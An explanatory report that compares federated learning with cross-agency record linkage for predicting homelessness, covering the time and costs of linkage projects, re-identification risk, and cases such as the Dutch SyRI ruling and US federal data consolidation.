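# Federated learning as an alternative to linking records across government agencies: privacy and cost

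## Agency records, record linkage and federated learning

Public agencies and charities often keep records on the same people. A statistical model trained on all these records will usually predict outcomes, such as which newcomers to a city's homeless shelters will still be there in a year, more accurately than one trained on a single agency's share. The established way to combine the records is record linkage, in which staff work out which entries in different files belong to the same person and join them into one dataset. In federated learning, a newer method, the records stay where they are and the agencies exchange only the model. Linkage is slow and expensive and puts a great deal of personal information in one place, so how far federated learning can replace it is a practical question.

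### Why the records lie in pieces

Administrative records are the data an agency collects while running a service. An agency here is any public body or non-profit service that holds its own records. ADR UK, a British programme that opens such data to researchers, gives examples in its guide *What is administrative data?* that include school exam results, hospital appointments and incomes recorded by the tax office. Agencies rarely collect these records for research. The records cover only people who used the service, so they omit people who might have qualified for a programme but never entered it, as the National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2023) points out.

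Homeless shelters show how scattered such records can be. The largest of the shelters in Calgary, Canada, took in 6,839 different people in the year to March 2023, according to Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*. In *Enhancing Equitable Access to AI in Housing and Homelessness System of Care*, Taib, Wu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Calgary used eleven years of records from eight shelters, covering 6.8 million nights of shelter use by 50,455 people. The eight client lists add up to about 78,000 entries, so many people must have used more than one shelter. If someone spends a month in each of three shelters, each shelter's file shows only a one-month stay.

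The shelters don't keep one shared file, partly because their computer systems are often incompatible and many cities have no central body with the skills and equipment to merge the data. Clients also have no identity number that every agency recognises. Many shelters want to let people in with as few conditions as possible, and do not ask them to sign a data-sharing consent form. Masrani and colleagues note that non-profits in general tend to store their data in patchwork arrangements and have little in-house technical expertise. When San Francisco set up a single homelessness department, its staff counted 15 separate platforms among the city's outreach providers, none of which exchanged data with the others, according to Government Technology's *Single Platform Data System Serves All San Francisco Area Homelessness Outreach Professionals*.

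San Francisco responded by moving everyone onto one system, and the United States requires something similar nationwide. Each of 387 local planning bodies must maintain a shared database for the homelessness services in its area. In 2024 providers entered data for only 77% of shelter beds, according to GAO's *Agency Actions Could Improve Data on Shelter Program Use* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog. Local staff told the auditors that taking part requires too much time and money for some shelters that receive no federal funding. Shelters for victims of domestic violence are also among those outside the databases. Anyone who sleeps both at a shelter in the database and at one outside it may be counted twice in the national statistics, so the government's contractor has to estimate the overlap.

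### More people, or more facts about each person

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the formula's outputs fit past cases whose outcomes are known. Other agencies' records can help with training in two quite different ways.

Records from other institutions can add people to a model's training data. About 85% of those who enter a shelter for the first time leave quickly and without support, so the long-term users whom a shelter most wants to spot early are a small minority. The smallest of the eight Calgary shelters had 293 clients in the data. If the 85% figure holds there, it has around 44 long-term cases for both training and testing a model. The largest shelter, with 28,523 clients, would have more than 4,000. One institution's clients may also be unusual. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) note in *The Future of Digital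 Health with Federated Learning* that a model trained on one hospital's patients can predict badly for groups that the hospital rarely sees.

Linked records can also add facts about people already on file. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Using Linked Administrative Data to Advance Evidence-Based Policymaking* gives the example of a state education department that has thousands of data points about its services and pupils but cannot tell from them what happens to pupils outside school or after they leave. In Los Angeles County, researchers combined the records of seven county agencies, including health, mental health, probation, the sheriff and social services, to predict which residents would become homeless. Sharp spikes in a person's use of services were one warning sign, according to the California Policy Lab's *LA Could Better Target Homeless Prevention Services with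 Predictive Analytics* (2019). The announcement gives no result for a model trained on one agency's records alone, so it doesn't show how much the other agencies' records improved the predictions.

These two kinds of gain correspond to two ways in which a population's data can be divided. Picture all the records as one big table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. In a horizontal split, the agencies hold the same kinds of facts about, for the most part, different people, so the cut runs between rows. (Both tables here use invented figures.)

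| Held by | Person | Nights, month 1 | Nights, month 2 | Became a long-term user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter A | 1 | 28 | 30 | yes |
| Shelter A | 2 | 3 | 0 | no |
| Shelter B | 3 | 11 | 26 | yes |
| Shelter B | 4 | 5 | 1 | no |

In a vertical split, the agencies hold different facts about the same people, and the cut runs between columns.

| Person | Shelter's file: nights, month 1 | Benefits office's file: monthly payment | Hospital's file: emergency visits |
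|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | $0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | $850 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | $850 | 2 |

*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the horizontal case with two regional banks, which do the same business with different customers, and the vertical case with a bank and an online shop in the same city. Real agencies' records rarely divide so neatly. Calgary's shelters form a horizontal split, but some people are on several shelters' lists. A city that wanted to use records from its shelters, hospitals and benefits office together would have both kinds of split.

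### Linking the records, or sending out the model

Record linkage means finding which records in different files belong to the same person and joining them. This is fairly easy when the files share an identity number, and the Nordic countries, which gave such numbers to their whole populations, have used them in research for decades. Homelessness services have to match on names and birth dates instead, and *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (2025) stresses that errors in these vary between agencies. Linkage produces a linked dataset, a single file or database that holds each person's history across agencies. Washington State maintains a large one that draws on dozens of administrative systems. Its uses include predicting which groups are at risk of bad outcomes. In private record linkage, the agencies scramble the identifiers before anyone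 compares them, so they don't have to show names and birth dates to others. Both kinds of linkage require agreements, staff and money.

Federated learning trains one model on data held in several places by exchanging model parameters instead of records. The party running the process, called the coordinator, sends every agency the same starting model. Each agency trains it for a while on its own records and returns a model update, which contains either the new parameters or the changes to them. The coordinator averages the updates into a new shared model, sends that out, and repeats the round until the model stops improving. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) define the method as one in which each participant stores its raw data locally and transfers none of it. They also want the updates to carry no more information than the task needs.

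Federated learning began with phones and later spread to hospitals and other institutions. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google wanted to train models on people's typing and photos without copying either to a data centre. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), they named the approach after the "loose federation of participating devices" that does the training. A phone mostly holds its owner's data, so data spread across phones is split horizontally, and researchers rarely need to check whether two phones hold records on the same person. Data spread across agencies or other organisations can be split horizontally or vertically, and they constantly have to check which records refer to the same person.

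The best-known federated learning systems in everyday use still run on devices rather than between organisations, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, a 2025 interview study of people who build systems between organisations. *Federated Forensics* (2026), which is about police work, argues that the method was developed for settings where data owners cooperate and none has authority over the others, and that these conditions fail when several law-enforcement agencies are involved. Shelters may cooperate more easily than police agencies, but their systems would also have to run between organisations rather than on phones.

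Comparisons of record linkage and federated learning often include three training arrangements. In centralised training, the model is trained on the linked dataset. In federated training, the agencies keep their files and build one model together through rounds of updates. In isolated training, each agency builds a model using only its own file. Taib and colleagues consider isolated training the best description of most cities today.

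Centralised training usually serves as the yardstick. Yang and colleagues write V_SUM for the accuracy of a model trained on all the data together and V_FED for the accuracy of the federated one, and they say that a federated algorithm has "δ-accuracy loss" if

|V_FED − V_SUM| < δ

for some non-negative number δ. A small δ is good news, but it doesn't settle much by itself. If isolated training does nearly as well, the agencies had little reason to cooperate in the first place, so the gap between federated and isolated training matters just as much. There is a further wrinkle. The definition asks only that someone put all the data together, and one can pile up files without linking them. In the Calgary comparison, the centralised model has each person's records joined up as well, which is a harder standard for federated training to meet.

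### Precision and recall

Accuracy in this field usually means precision and recall. Precision is the share of people flagged by a model who go on to have the outcome. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged.

The Los Angeles model had much higher precision than recall. Of the 3,000 people it flagged as the most likely to become homeless in 2017, about 1,380 did, a precision of 46%. The California Policy Lab puts new cases at about 34,000 a year, counting 14,000 people who become homeless for the first time and 20,000 who do so again after at least six months in housing. Dividing 1,380 by 34,000 gives a recall of roughly 4%. This is an estimate from yearly totals, but it fits the lab's other figures. The flagged people were 27 times as likely to become homeless as the average client, which implies an average risk of 1.7%, and 34,000 is 1.7% of the two million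 clients.

A longer list raises recall and lowers precision. The 1% of clients at greatest risk, some 20,000 people, account for nearly 6,900 of the new cases, which works out at a precision of about 35% and a recall of about 20%. Which list is better depends on how many people the agency can help. The county's prevention unit, which finds its clients through a model of this kind, serves about 700 people a year, according to Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*. With so few places it can put up with low recall, and it needs high precision. (Whether the help itself prevents homelessness is a separate matter, and the results of a randomised trial are due in 2027.)

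Precision and recall figures are only comparable when the task and the population are the same. *A classification model of homelessness using integrated administrative data* reports a recall, which health researchers call "sensitivity", of 77.8%, compared with 4%. But that model identifies people who are already homeless and whose records don't show it, which is probably easier than forecasting.

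### The claim

In the Calgary paper, Musa Taib, Jiajun Wu, Steve Drew and Geoffrey Messier argue that federated learning avoids much of the privacy risk and cost of linking agency records by "eliminating the necessity for direct data linkage". Linkage, they say, raises serious privacy concerns and takes complicated logistics and substantial resources. With federated learning, agencies train on their records without moving them, which the researchers say keeps individual records confidential and saves money that can go into services. They also hold that agencies can work this way without asking clients to consent to data sharing across agency boundaries.

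The heading above that passage makes only the milder claim that federated models "reduce the need for data linkage". The evidence is a simulation on the records of the eight shelters, in which the federated model performed nearly as well as the centralised one. The simulation used only the dates on which people slept in a shelter, so it tested a horizontal split. Adding hospital visits or benefit payments would create a vertical split, which the simulation did not test.

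## How records are linked, and where the time and money go

A record linkage project begins with getting permission to use the records and ends, often years later, with destroying them. Most projects with published costs are research studies, many in health, so they are only a rough guide to what a city would spend to link records for a service. A city may already have the legal power to use its own files, but it would need continually updated data, whereas many researchers can work from a single extract.

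Much of the evidence comes from four projects. In England, the LAUNCHES study joined five national datasets to follow people with congenital heart disease through hospital and intensive care. Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road to Hell Winds On*, counted the study's documents, charges and delays. Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment*, logged their dealings with eight New Zealand agencies while seeking records on 859 people whose mothers or grandmothers had joined trials of a steroid treatment in pregnancy. Iveson and Deary (2019), in *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*, describe an attempt to join health and census records to the results of an intelligence test that Scottish children took in 1947. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Privacy Preserving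 Record Linkage (PPRL) to Link Data*, report on a United States pilot in which two federal statistical agencies that had never shared data linked a national health survey to a yearly census of new doctorates.

### Permission

The project team needs a legal basis, usually either each person's consent or a law that allows the use of records without it. Consent is expensive. The New Zealand team spent about 45 minutes of staff time per person on it, or roughly NZ$41,000 in total at the study's hourly wage, which is twice the rest of the linkage cost. The team left this out of its totals because every other way of following people up would also have required consent. The English team couldn't realistically contact every past heart patient, so it applied to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers requests to use patients' data without their consent.

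Lawyers can disagree about whether a law allows sharing. In Scotland, Iveson and Deary's forms for census data waited three months in a queue because the agencies took applications in batches of about five. Then the government lawyer handling them left. The new lawyer would not accept the section of the Census Act that an earlier project had relied on, and the two sides did not agree on a different section until April 2018. Another committee asked the researchers to keep the data for two years instead of five. They received approval in August 2018, two years after starting.

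Ethics review was quicker. The Scottish committee gave its approval 11 days after the final submission, though the researchers had already spent three and a half months preparing. Part of that time went on finding out that the approval for an earlier study of the same people no longer held. In England, approvals from the university, the ethics committee and the Confidentiality Advisory Group took eight months in total, and the applications to the bodies that hold the data took another three to seven months. Taylor, Crowe and colleagues (2021) say in *The road to hell is paved with good intentions* that they had allowed six months for the whole process, but they received the last dataset two and a half years after the start.

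Setting up LAUNCHES required 39 documents, 345 pages in all, which the team sent to 11 regulators in 133 submissions. The forms asked for much of the same content in slightly different words. Some approval committees met once a month or less, so narrowly missing a meeting delayed approval by a month or more. Taylor and colleagues attribute part of the burden to fear of making a legal mistake. Fines for breaching data protection law can reach €20 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover. They also think each regulator behaves as if nobody else were checking.

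The two American agencies took ten months to negotiate their data sharing agreement, with input from lawyers, security chiefs, statisticians and confidentiality officers. The US health department had already cleared the matching software for another project, but the agencies decided this clearance did not meet their requirements and went through the security review again. Each agency also had to agree a software licence with the supplier, which took about four months.

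Linking federal records to state records is harder still. The Urban Institute's *Linking State and Federal Data to Strengthen Federal Program Evaluation* lists privacy laws that differ from state to state, a lack of precedents, and state agencies with few staff to spare. Many states also get some of their data from outside sources, so the team had to establish who owned it before anyone could sign an agreement. While they waited for the real records, the researchers wrote and tested their code on synthetic ones. A city linking charities' shelter records to a state's benefit records would probably face problems more like these than those in the pilot between two federal agencies.

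An agency can also refuse to supply data. Seven of the eight New Zealand agencies agreed, but the Ministry of Social Development, which holds the records of benefit payments, declined because it lacked the capacity for so large a task. Those records would be among the most useful for a model of homelessness.

### Extraction, matching and checking

Once the agreements are in place, each agency's data staff extract the agreed fields, but they don't always get it right the first time. Three of the nine extracts that Taylor and colleagues received lacked fields or details the team had asked for, and correcting them caused delays of 17, five and four months. New Zealand's justice ministry emailed each person's convictions separately as a PDF, rather than sending a table ready for analysis.

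Staff then clean the identifiers so that each person's details appear in the same format in every file. In the American pilot, the agencies had to agree on how to write dates and how to handle nicknames. They gave each version of a person's name its own row, so that any version could produce a match. Each agency also sent a trial batch of 10,000 records first, which exposed faults in the data early enough to fix them.

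Agencies can match the records themselves or leave the matching to a separate linkage unit or a contractor. The LAUNCHES team had planned to use a central body but feared delays, so each data holder matched its own records to the identifiers from the national heart audit. In Scotland, a trusted third party replaces each person's name with a random index number. The Americans used private record linkage, in which a contractor compared scrambled identifiers.

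The New Zealand team had the easiest job, because the country's health agencies share an identity number and everyone in the study had consented. The justice ministry had no such number, so it matched people on name, sex, birth date and address. The team still needed two years and four months to obtain all the data, so difficulty in matching people can't be the main reason linkage is slow.

Someone still has to check the matches, often by eye. *Understanding Pathways into Care-homes using Data (UnPiCD study)* reports that staff on a Scottish project reviewed about 7% of the records by hand and removed 1.0% that they could not tie to a health number. In New Zealand, researchers compared some of their laboratory data with clinical records and noticed that results were missing. Some people had more than one health number, and a faulty filter had dropped all results filed under the second. The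 laboratory service extracted all the data again, which revealed two more cases of diabetes and 38 more of abnormal blood fats. The team had to rerun its analyses, but its conclusions did not change.

In the American pilot, the software processed 827,558 records and assigned 93% of them to an individual, but fewer people in the health survey matched a doctorate record than the analysts expected. The doctorate file began in 2012, so nobody with an older degree could match, which may explain part of the shortfall. The analysts also found that the software had often assigned different versions of one person's name to different people. They couldn't find out why, because the contractor had already destroyed the scrambled identifiers, as the agreement required it to do within 30 days of delivering the data. They could still estimate the overall quality of the linkage by comparing the matches with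 the education levels people had reported in the health survey.

### Storage, renewal and destruction

Analysts usually work on linked records inside a secure environment and may take out only results that its staff have checked. For two side studies, Iveson and Deary used a monitored room in Edinburgh. They filed ten forms to get their statistical software working there, and from March 2018 the staff could take up to 20 working days to check a final set of results.

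Permissions also expire. Most of the English data holders required LAUNCHES to renew its agreements every year, even though the team had given them its end date at the start. Any change of staff, aim or end date also required an amendment. Renewals and five minor amendments generated another 75 documents over the life of the study, and each minor amendment took one to four months per approval. Requesting a single extra field from NHS Digital, which held the hospital and death records, could cost as much as the original extract. When one dataset passed to a new controller, Taylor and colleagues waited 18 months to hear how to renew, then learned that their agreement had lapsed and the renewal was urgent. The signed version arrived eight months later.

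The same group then wanted to use the LAUNCHES data in a second study, CHAMPION, with two datasets added. The regulators treated it as a new project, so the team started again with 44 documents and 12 regulators. Permission to reuse data the university already held took one year and ten months. The additional datasets took another year and a half.

CHAMPION's data charges came to £24,456, including £8,700 for an amendment that extended the end date of the heart and death records from 2017 to 2022. Approvals for that update took ten months and delivery took seven. This delay may be the biggest discouragement to using linked records for prediction, because patterns of shelter use change and an agency can't wait 17 months whenever it wants to retrain its model. Its original agreement would need to provide for regular updates.

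The team must destroy the linked dataset when the project ends. The researchers looked for an organisation to keep it permanently, but the governance requirements deterred two possible custodians. Their funder instead paid them to publish the code that prepared the data. Anyone who wants the dataset will have to apply for the records again and rebuild it.

### What the time and money pay for

The table compares the time each project spent on permission with the time it took to produce the data.

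| Project | Getting permission | Preparing, matching and delivering data |
|---|---|---|
| LAUNCHES, England | 8 months for study approvals, then 3 to 7 for data applications | 7 to 10 months |
| Census studies, Scotland | 24 months | more than 10 months, with no data delivered |
| New Zealand study | 193 days on average from enquiry to approval | 52 days on average from first identifiers to first data |
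| US federal pilot | 10 months for the agreement | 3 months to build and test the first matching system, during the negotiations |

Permission took longer in every case. Much of the delay in the right-hand column also came from waiting for staff rather than from computing. Scotland's indexing team had a backlog and too few staff, which is partly why the researchers still had no data after 34 months. In England, the teams that run the national audits sometimes had to put their daily work first.

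None of the four projects timed the computing separately, but the quickest delivery in New Zealand gives an upper limit for one agency. The Accident Compensation Corporation, which holds accident and injury records, sent its first data four days after it received the identifiers. All the extraction and matching for that delivery therefore took at most four of the 441 days between the first enquiry and the first data.

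LAUNCHES had paid £55,650 in data charges by the time of the 2026 paper. Data holders can charge for reviewing applications as well as for processing, linking and transferring records, and the total isn't broken down by activity. It also excludes the cost of the study's own staff. The team had to increase the post for managing applications from 20% to 40% of full time during the set-up.

The New Zealand total of NZ$20,827 consists of NZ$19,196 in agency fees and NZ$1,631 in staff time. Shahbaz and colleagues say that the staff figure, 8% of the total, is probably a substantial underestimate. It covers only about 25 hours of logged actions such as emails, calls and meetings with agencies, and omits the weekly team meetings, the lawyers' review of contracts, the preparation of identifiers and the recoding of the data. Some of the fees are also estimates, because five invoices had not arrived.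 The largest fee, NZ$8,224, was for the convictions that came as PDFs. The ministry charged by the person, so the fee looks more like a price for clerical work than for computer time.

There is little evidence on the costs of operational projects. LINKEDin, a South African programme to stop tuberculosis patients dropping out of care before treatment, cost $7,534 a month across two provinces. Staff accounted for 87% of this and running a provincial data centre for 8%, according to *An economic evaluation of the LINKEDin study*. These figures cover patient follow-up, so they don't measure the cost of linkage, but they suggest that data processing can be a small share of a working service's costs.

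The evidence suggests that permission and labour are the main costs, though nobody has cleanly separated them from the cost of computing. Federated learning removes the need to copy records to a central file, but it may still require many of the same approvals.

### What linkage is worth

Linkage can be cheap compared with collecting the same facts again. Shahbaz and colleagues estimated the cost of following up groups of different sizes by linkage, questionnaire, and in-person assessment with blood tests.

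| People followed up | Linkage | Questionnaires | In-person assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | NZ$12,858 | NZ$1,368 | NZ$13,508 |
| 859 (the actual study) | NZ$20,827 | NZ$11,753 | NZ$116,085 |
| 5,000 | NZ$72,211 | NZ$68,408 | NZ$675,400 |

For the actual study, linkage cost less than a fifth as much as in-person assessment would have, but nearly twice as much as questionnaires. Linkage gets cheaper per person as the group grows, because several agencies charged, or were expected to charge, a flat fee. For 5,000 people, it would cost about NZ$14 each, close to the price of a questionnaire. Most of that is the justice ministry's per-person charge for conviction records, which would total NZ$55,000. Without those records, linkage would be by far the cheapest method at that size.

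The questionnaires also missed some participants and some illnesses. The researchers obtained agency data on 96% of participants and questionnaires from 85%. Administrative records alone revealed two to three times as many cases of diabetes, abnormal blood fats and asthma, although the questionnaires were better at finding high blood pressure and mental illness. In England, LAUNCHES and CHAMPION have so far led to 17 published papers. Taylor and colleagues say the analyses would have been impossible without linked data, but they criticize the process of getting it.

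The New Zealand comparison shows that linkage can be expensive and still be the cheapest option. It doesn't settle whether linkage is good value for a city that wants to predict homelessness, because such a city is unlikely to send a questionnaire to everyone who uses its services.

### Systems that stay linked

Many of these costs recur because each project starts from nothing. A standing linked data system keeps the records joined, or at least keeps the agreements and staff in place, so later projects can share the setup cost.

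Iveson and Deary could compare the two approaches directly. While they waited for the census data, they ran their two side studies on the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which already links census, education and hospital records for 5.3% of the population. Researchers apply in one place, and the agencies had agreed the procedures in advance. Approval came within two months of starting the application, and the data arrived about two weeks later. The same researchers, studying members of the same 1947 cohort, still did not have the census data after 34 months by the other route. But the Scottish Longitudinal Study covers only about one person in twenty, so it would be of little use to a shelter trying to identify individual clients at risk.

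A country can also centralise permission and leave the records where they are until someone needs them. Finland passed a law in 2019 that set up one authority to issue permits for health and social data from many sources. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) reports that waiting times fell from as much as 14 months to a few months on average. The Netherlands has largely solved the technical side of secure access and has excellent computing facilities for it, but it has no such authority. Researchers there apply separately to each data holder, each of which sets its own terms and fees, and approvals still often take many months.

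Australia has seven linkage units for its states and territories and one national unit, according to *The burdensome logistics of data linkage in Australia*. A permanent unit helps with the matching, but applicants still need approvals. In Tasmania, they need the consent of an ethics committee and of every agency whose data they want. *Tasmanian Data Linkage Unit* reports that the wait also depends on the unit's workload and on how many matches its staff must check by hand.

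In the United States, some governments run these systems themselves. New York City's is in the mayor's office and South Carolina's is in a state fiscal agency. Hosts like these have legal authority to hold protected data and receive continuing public funding, according to AISP (2025), a University of Pennsylvania centre that advises on integrated data. They also must compete with the rest of the government for resources.

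Few figures have been published for the cost of a standing system. *Implementing a Biomedical Data Warehouse From Blueprint to Bedside* reports that a French university hospital's data warehouse cost €2.6 million for infrastructure, licences and staff, covering construction from 2018 to 2022 and maintenance in 2022 and 2023. That figure is for a single hospital, which did not have to negotiate with other agencies or match their clients to its own. Split among 50 projects, the cost would be €52,000 each, which is in the same range as LAUNCHES's data charges. Split among five, it would be €520,000 each. *Linking health survey data with health insurance data*, which describes a Belgian project, similarly argues that linking many datasets is cost-effective only with infrastructure that several institutions can use.

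How much federated learning could save therefore depends a good deal on what a city already has. Where a standing system already covers the right agencies, most of the set-up money has been spent, and training on the linked dataset may be cheaper. A city with eight separate shelter databases and no central body to join them has far more set-up cost to avoid. A standing system also reduces privacy, because it saves time by keeping many people's records, or the means of joining them, permanently in place.

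## The privacy risks of a linked dataset

An agency in a linkage project usually shares its client list first, because whoever does the matching needs names, birth dates or similar identifiers from every file. Some lists are sensitive even without other facts, such as a shelter's list, which shows who has been homeless. Private record linkage hides the names by scrambling the identifiers, but the party that compares them can still learn how many clients two agencies share. Once the files are joined, further risks come from the combined facts and the uses people later find for them.

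### How joined facts single people out

Removing the names from a linked dataset doesn't make it anonymous. Suppose a city has one million residents. One agency's file sorts them by sex, 20 age bands and 50 districts, which makes 2,000 groups averaging 500 people. Another agency's file sorts them by 500 occupations and ten income bands, which makes 5,000 groups averaging 200. A neighbour who knows someone's age, sex and district can narrow the first file to about 500 rows, but can't tell which row is that person's.

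The joined file has 2,000 × 5,000 = 10 million possible groups for only one million people. Any other resident has a 1 in 10 million chance of falling into the same group as a given person, and there are 999,999 others. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^999,999 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

so about 90% of people are alone in their group. Adding one more fact with ten possible values raises the share to 99%.

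| Facts known to the neighbour | Possible groups | Average people per group | Share of people alone in their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file only | 2,000 | 500 | almost none |
| Second file only | 5,000 | 200 | almost none |
| Both files | 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both files and a ten-valued fact | 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A neighbour who knows both sets of facts can therefore usually find the one row that matches them and read everything else in it, such as hospital visits or debts.

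The calculation assumes that the two sets of facts are independent and that people are spread evenly over the groups. Neither is true of real data. Income depends on age and district, for example, so many of the 10 million combinations are empty and people are concentrated in the rest. Dependence and uneven spread both lower the share of people who are alone in their combination, so 90% is an upper limit for this number of groups. If each of the 5,000 groups lay entirely inside one of the 2,000, joining the files would single out nobody. But even if most people share their combination with others, a person with hundreds of shelter nights and a rare illness stands out.

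One agency's file can also be enough to identify a person. There are more than a billion possible patterns of presence and absence over 30 nights, so anyone who remembers enough of the dates a client stayed at a shelter may be able to identify that client in a full log of stays. Federated learning keeps those logs at the shelter, but it doesn't make it any harder for the shelter's own staff to identify clients from them.

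### Breaches

*Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (Venzke, 2025), a policy paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, lists cybersecurity breaches among the risks of consolidating federal databases. Someone who breaks into a linked dataset gets every agency's records, already joined, instead of only the records held in one shelter's system.

The linked dataset is an extra copy of the records, because agencies still need their own eight files to run their services. Linkage could improve security if it replaced those files, since one well-guarded file is easier to protect than eight badly guarded ones. If every system had the same yearly chance of a breach, the extra copy would double the expected number of records exposed, even before counting the harm done by joining them. The real increase may be a good deal smaller, because a professional data centre is probably much safer than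 a small charity's server. Federated learning avoids the extra copy, although model updates can leak some information about the records behind them.

### Reuse and mistrust

People give information to an agency because they want a service or because the law requires it. *Best Practices and Laws Governing Cross-Agency Education and Workforce Data Sharing* (2025), by the American advocacy group Data Quality Campaign, describes this exchange as a social contract in which the government agrees, with narrow exceptions, to use the information only for the purpose for which people provided it. Linkage makes the contract easier to break, because facts collected by one agency become useful to another. For example, a shelter records where people slept to manage its beds, but a benefits office could use the same records to check whether a claimant lives at the address on the claim.

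In a project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, Dutch authorities linked water companies' consumption figures to other records in 65 municipalities to check the living situation of people on social assistance, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a judgment on a later system. The water companies had presumably collected those figures for billing.

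The judges in The Hague thought it plausible that people become less willing to provide data when they don't trust the privacy protections. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes similar reluctance in homelessness services, where people who deeply mistrust shelter staff after being ignored, disrespected or housed in unsafe conditions refuse to answer long, intrusive questions. Their mistrust comes mainly from how services treated them, so it's only indirect evidence about linkage. But the paper also cites a food programme that kept few records, partly to protect its clients' immigration status.

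Mistrust also damages predictive models, because some people stay away from agencies and others withhold information. A model trained on the resulting incomplete data may miss those who most need help.

### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system that linked agencies' records to find possible fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It gained a legal basis in 2014. Municipalities, the tax office, two benefits agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could ask the social affairs minister to use it. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions and debts, and the Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

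A foundation that handled data exchange for municipalities joined the records, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and made a key file showing which code belonged to whom. Software then scored the coded records against a risk model, giving points for each warning sign and more for rarer ones. If the total reached a cut-off, the foundation used the key file to identify the person and sent the case to the labour inspectorate's analysts, who decided whether it deserved investigation. The foundation had four weeks to destroy its remaining files. The minister could keep the resulting risk reports for two years, and police and prosecutors could request them.

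Civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the judges ruled that the legislation on using SyRI had no binding effect because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the cost of fraud, which the state put at €0.5 billion to €1 billion for welfare fraud alone, justified action. They objected because outsiders could not check how SyRI worked, not because it linked records. The state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it, so the judges could not verify the state's description of the model as a simple decision tree. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or even that it had produced a risk report about them. Each agency decided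 for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the full combination of data beforehand.

The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that the model would make biased connections, for example to poverty or an immigrant background. Without access to the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this.

SyRI's coded identities and separate processor protected residents the model never flagged. They offered little protection to those it flagged, because the purpose of the system was to identify them. A city that predicts homelessness has kinder aims but faces the same limit, since a caseworker has to know who someone is to offer them help. Federated learning would not have answered the judges' main objections either, because a government can keep a fraud model secret and leave people uninformed about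 it without moving any records.

### The US drive to combine federal records

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos", with the stated aim of reducing waste, fraud and abuse. It told agency heads to let agencies share and consolidate unclassified records. According to Akin Gump's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), it also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held in third-party databases. The Conference Board's *Sharing Federal Data Across Agencies Raises Privacy and Oversight Concerns* (2025) notes that this includes unemployment insurance data. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy.

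If a charity links its files to a state programme's, the federal government might later ask the state for the linked data under the order. The order's legal limits are uncertain. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose personal information without consent, and the Data Quality Campaign doubts that any exception covers a general search for waste and fraud. Several education and workforce laws also specify that they do not authorise a national database of individuals.

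Two related projects have reached the appeals courts. One is SAVE, which since 1986 has let agencies check the immigration status of non-citizens who apply for public benefits. A separate March 2025 order on elections directed the Department of Homeland Security to help states check voters' citizenship. Two months later, the department launched a version of SAVE that also searches Social Security records and accepts bulk queries.

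The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a SAVE query works. A state uploads details such as a voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends Homeland Security the person's full name, birth date, full Social Security number and citizenship status. The Social Security Administration can therefore disclose a person's full number to Homeland Security even when the state provided only part of it.

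The records can also be wrong. A registered voter in Louisiana, who belongs to one of the organisations challenging the new version of SAVE in court, showed that Social Security's files did not reflect her naturalisation. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that SAVE has wrongly flagged other citizens. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that states and other users have run tens of millions of voters through the new version. An error rate of one in a thousand would affect tens of thousands of them.

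In June 2026 a district judge ruled that the administration had broken the law by creating a centralised database of personal records, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026). An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, but the U.S. Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September. The majority thought a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the limits in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, because it bars anyone from restricting the sending of citizenship information to Homeland Security "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Justice Jackson, dissenting, argued that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies but does not displace other laws that limit disclosure. The Court has not finally decided the case, and the database, SAVE, can run in the meantime.

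The other project concerns tax records. After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. That month, *The IRS Is Building a Vast System to Share Millions of Taxpayers' Data* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reported that the IRS's chief counsel had refused a demand for more than seven million addresses and lost the job two days later.

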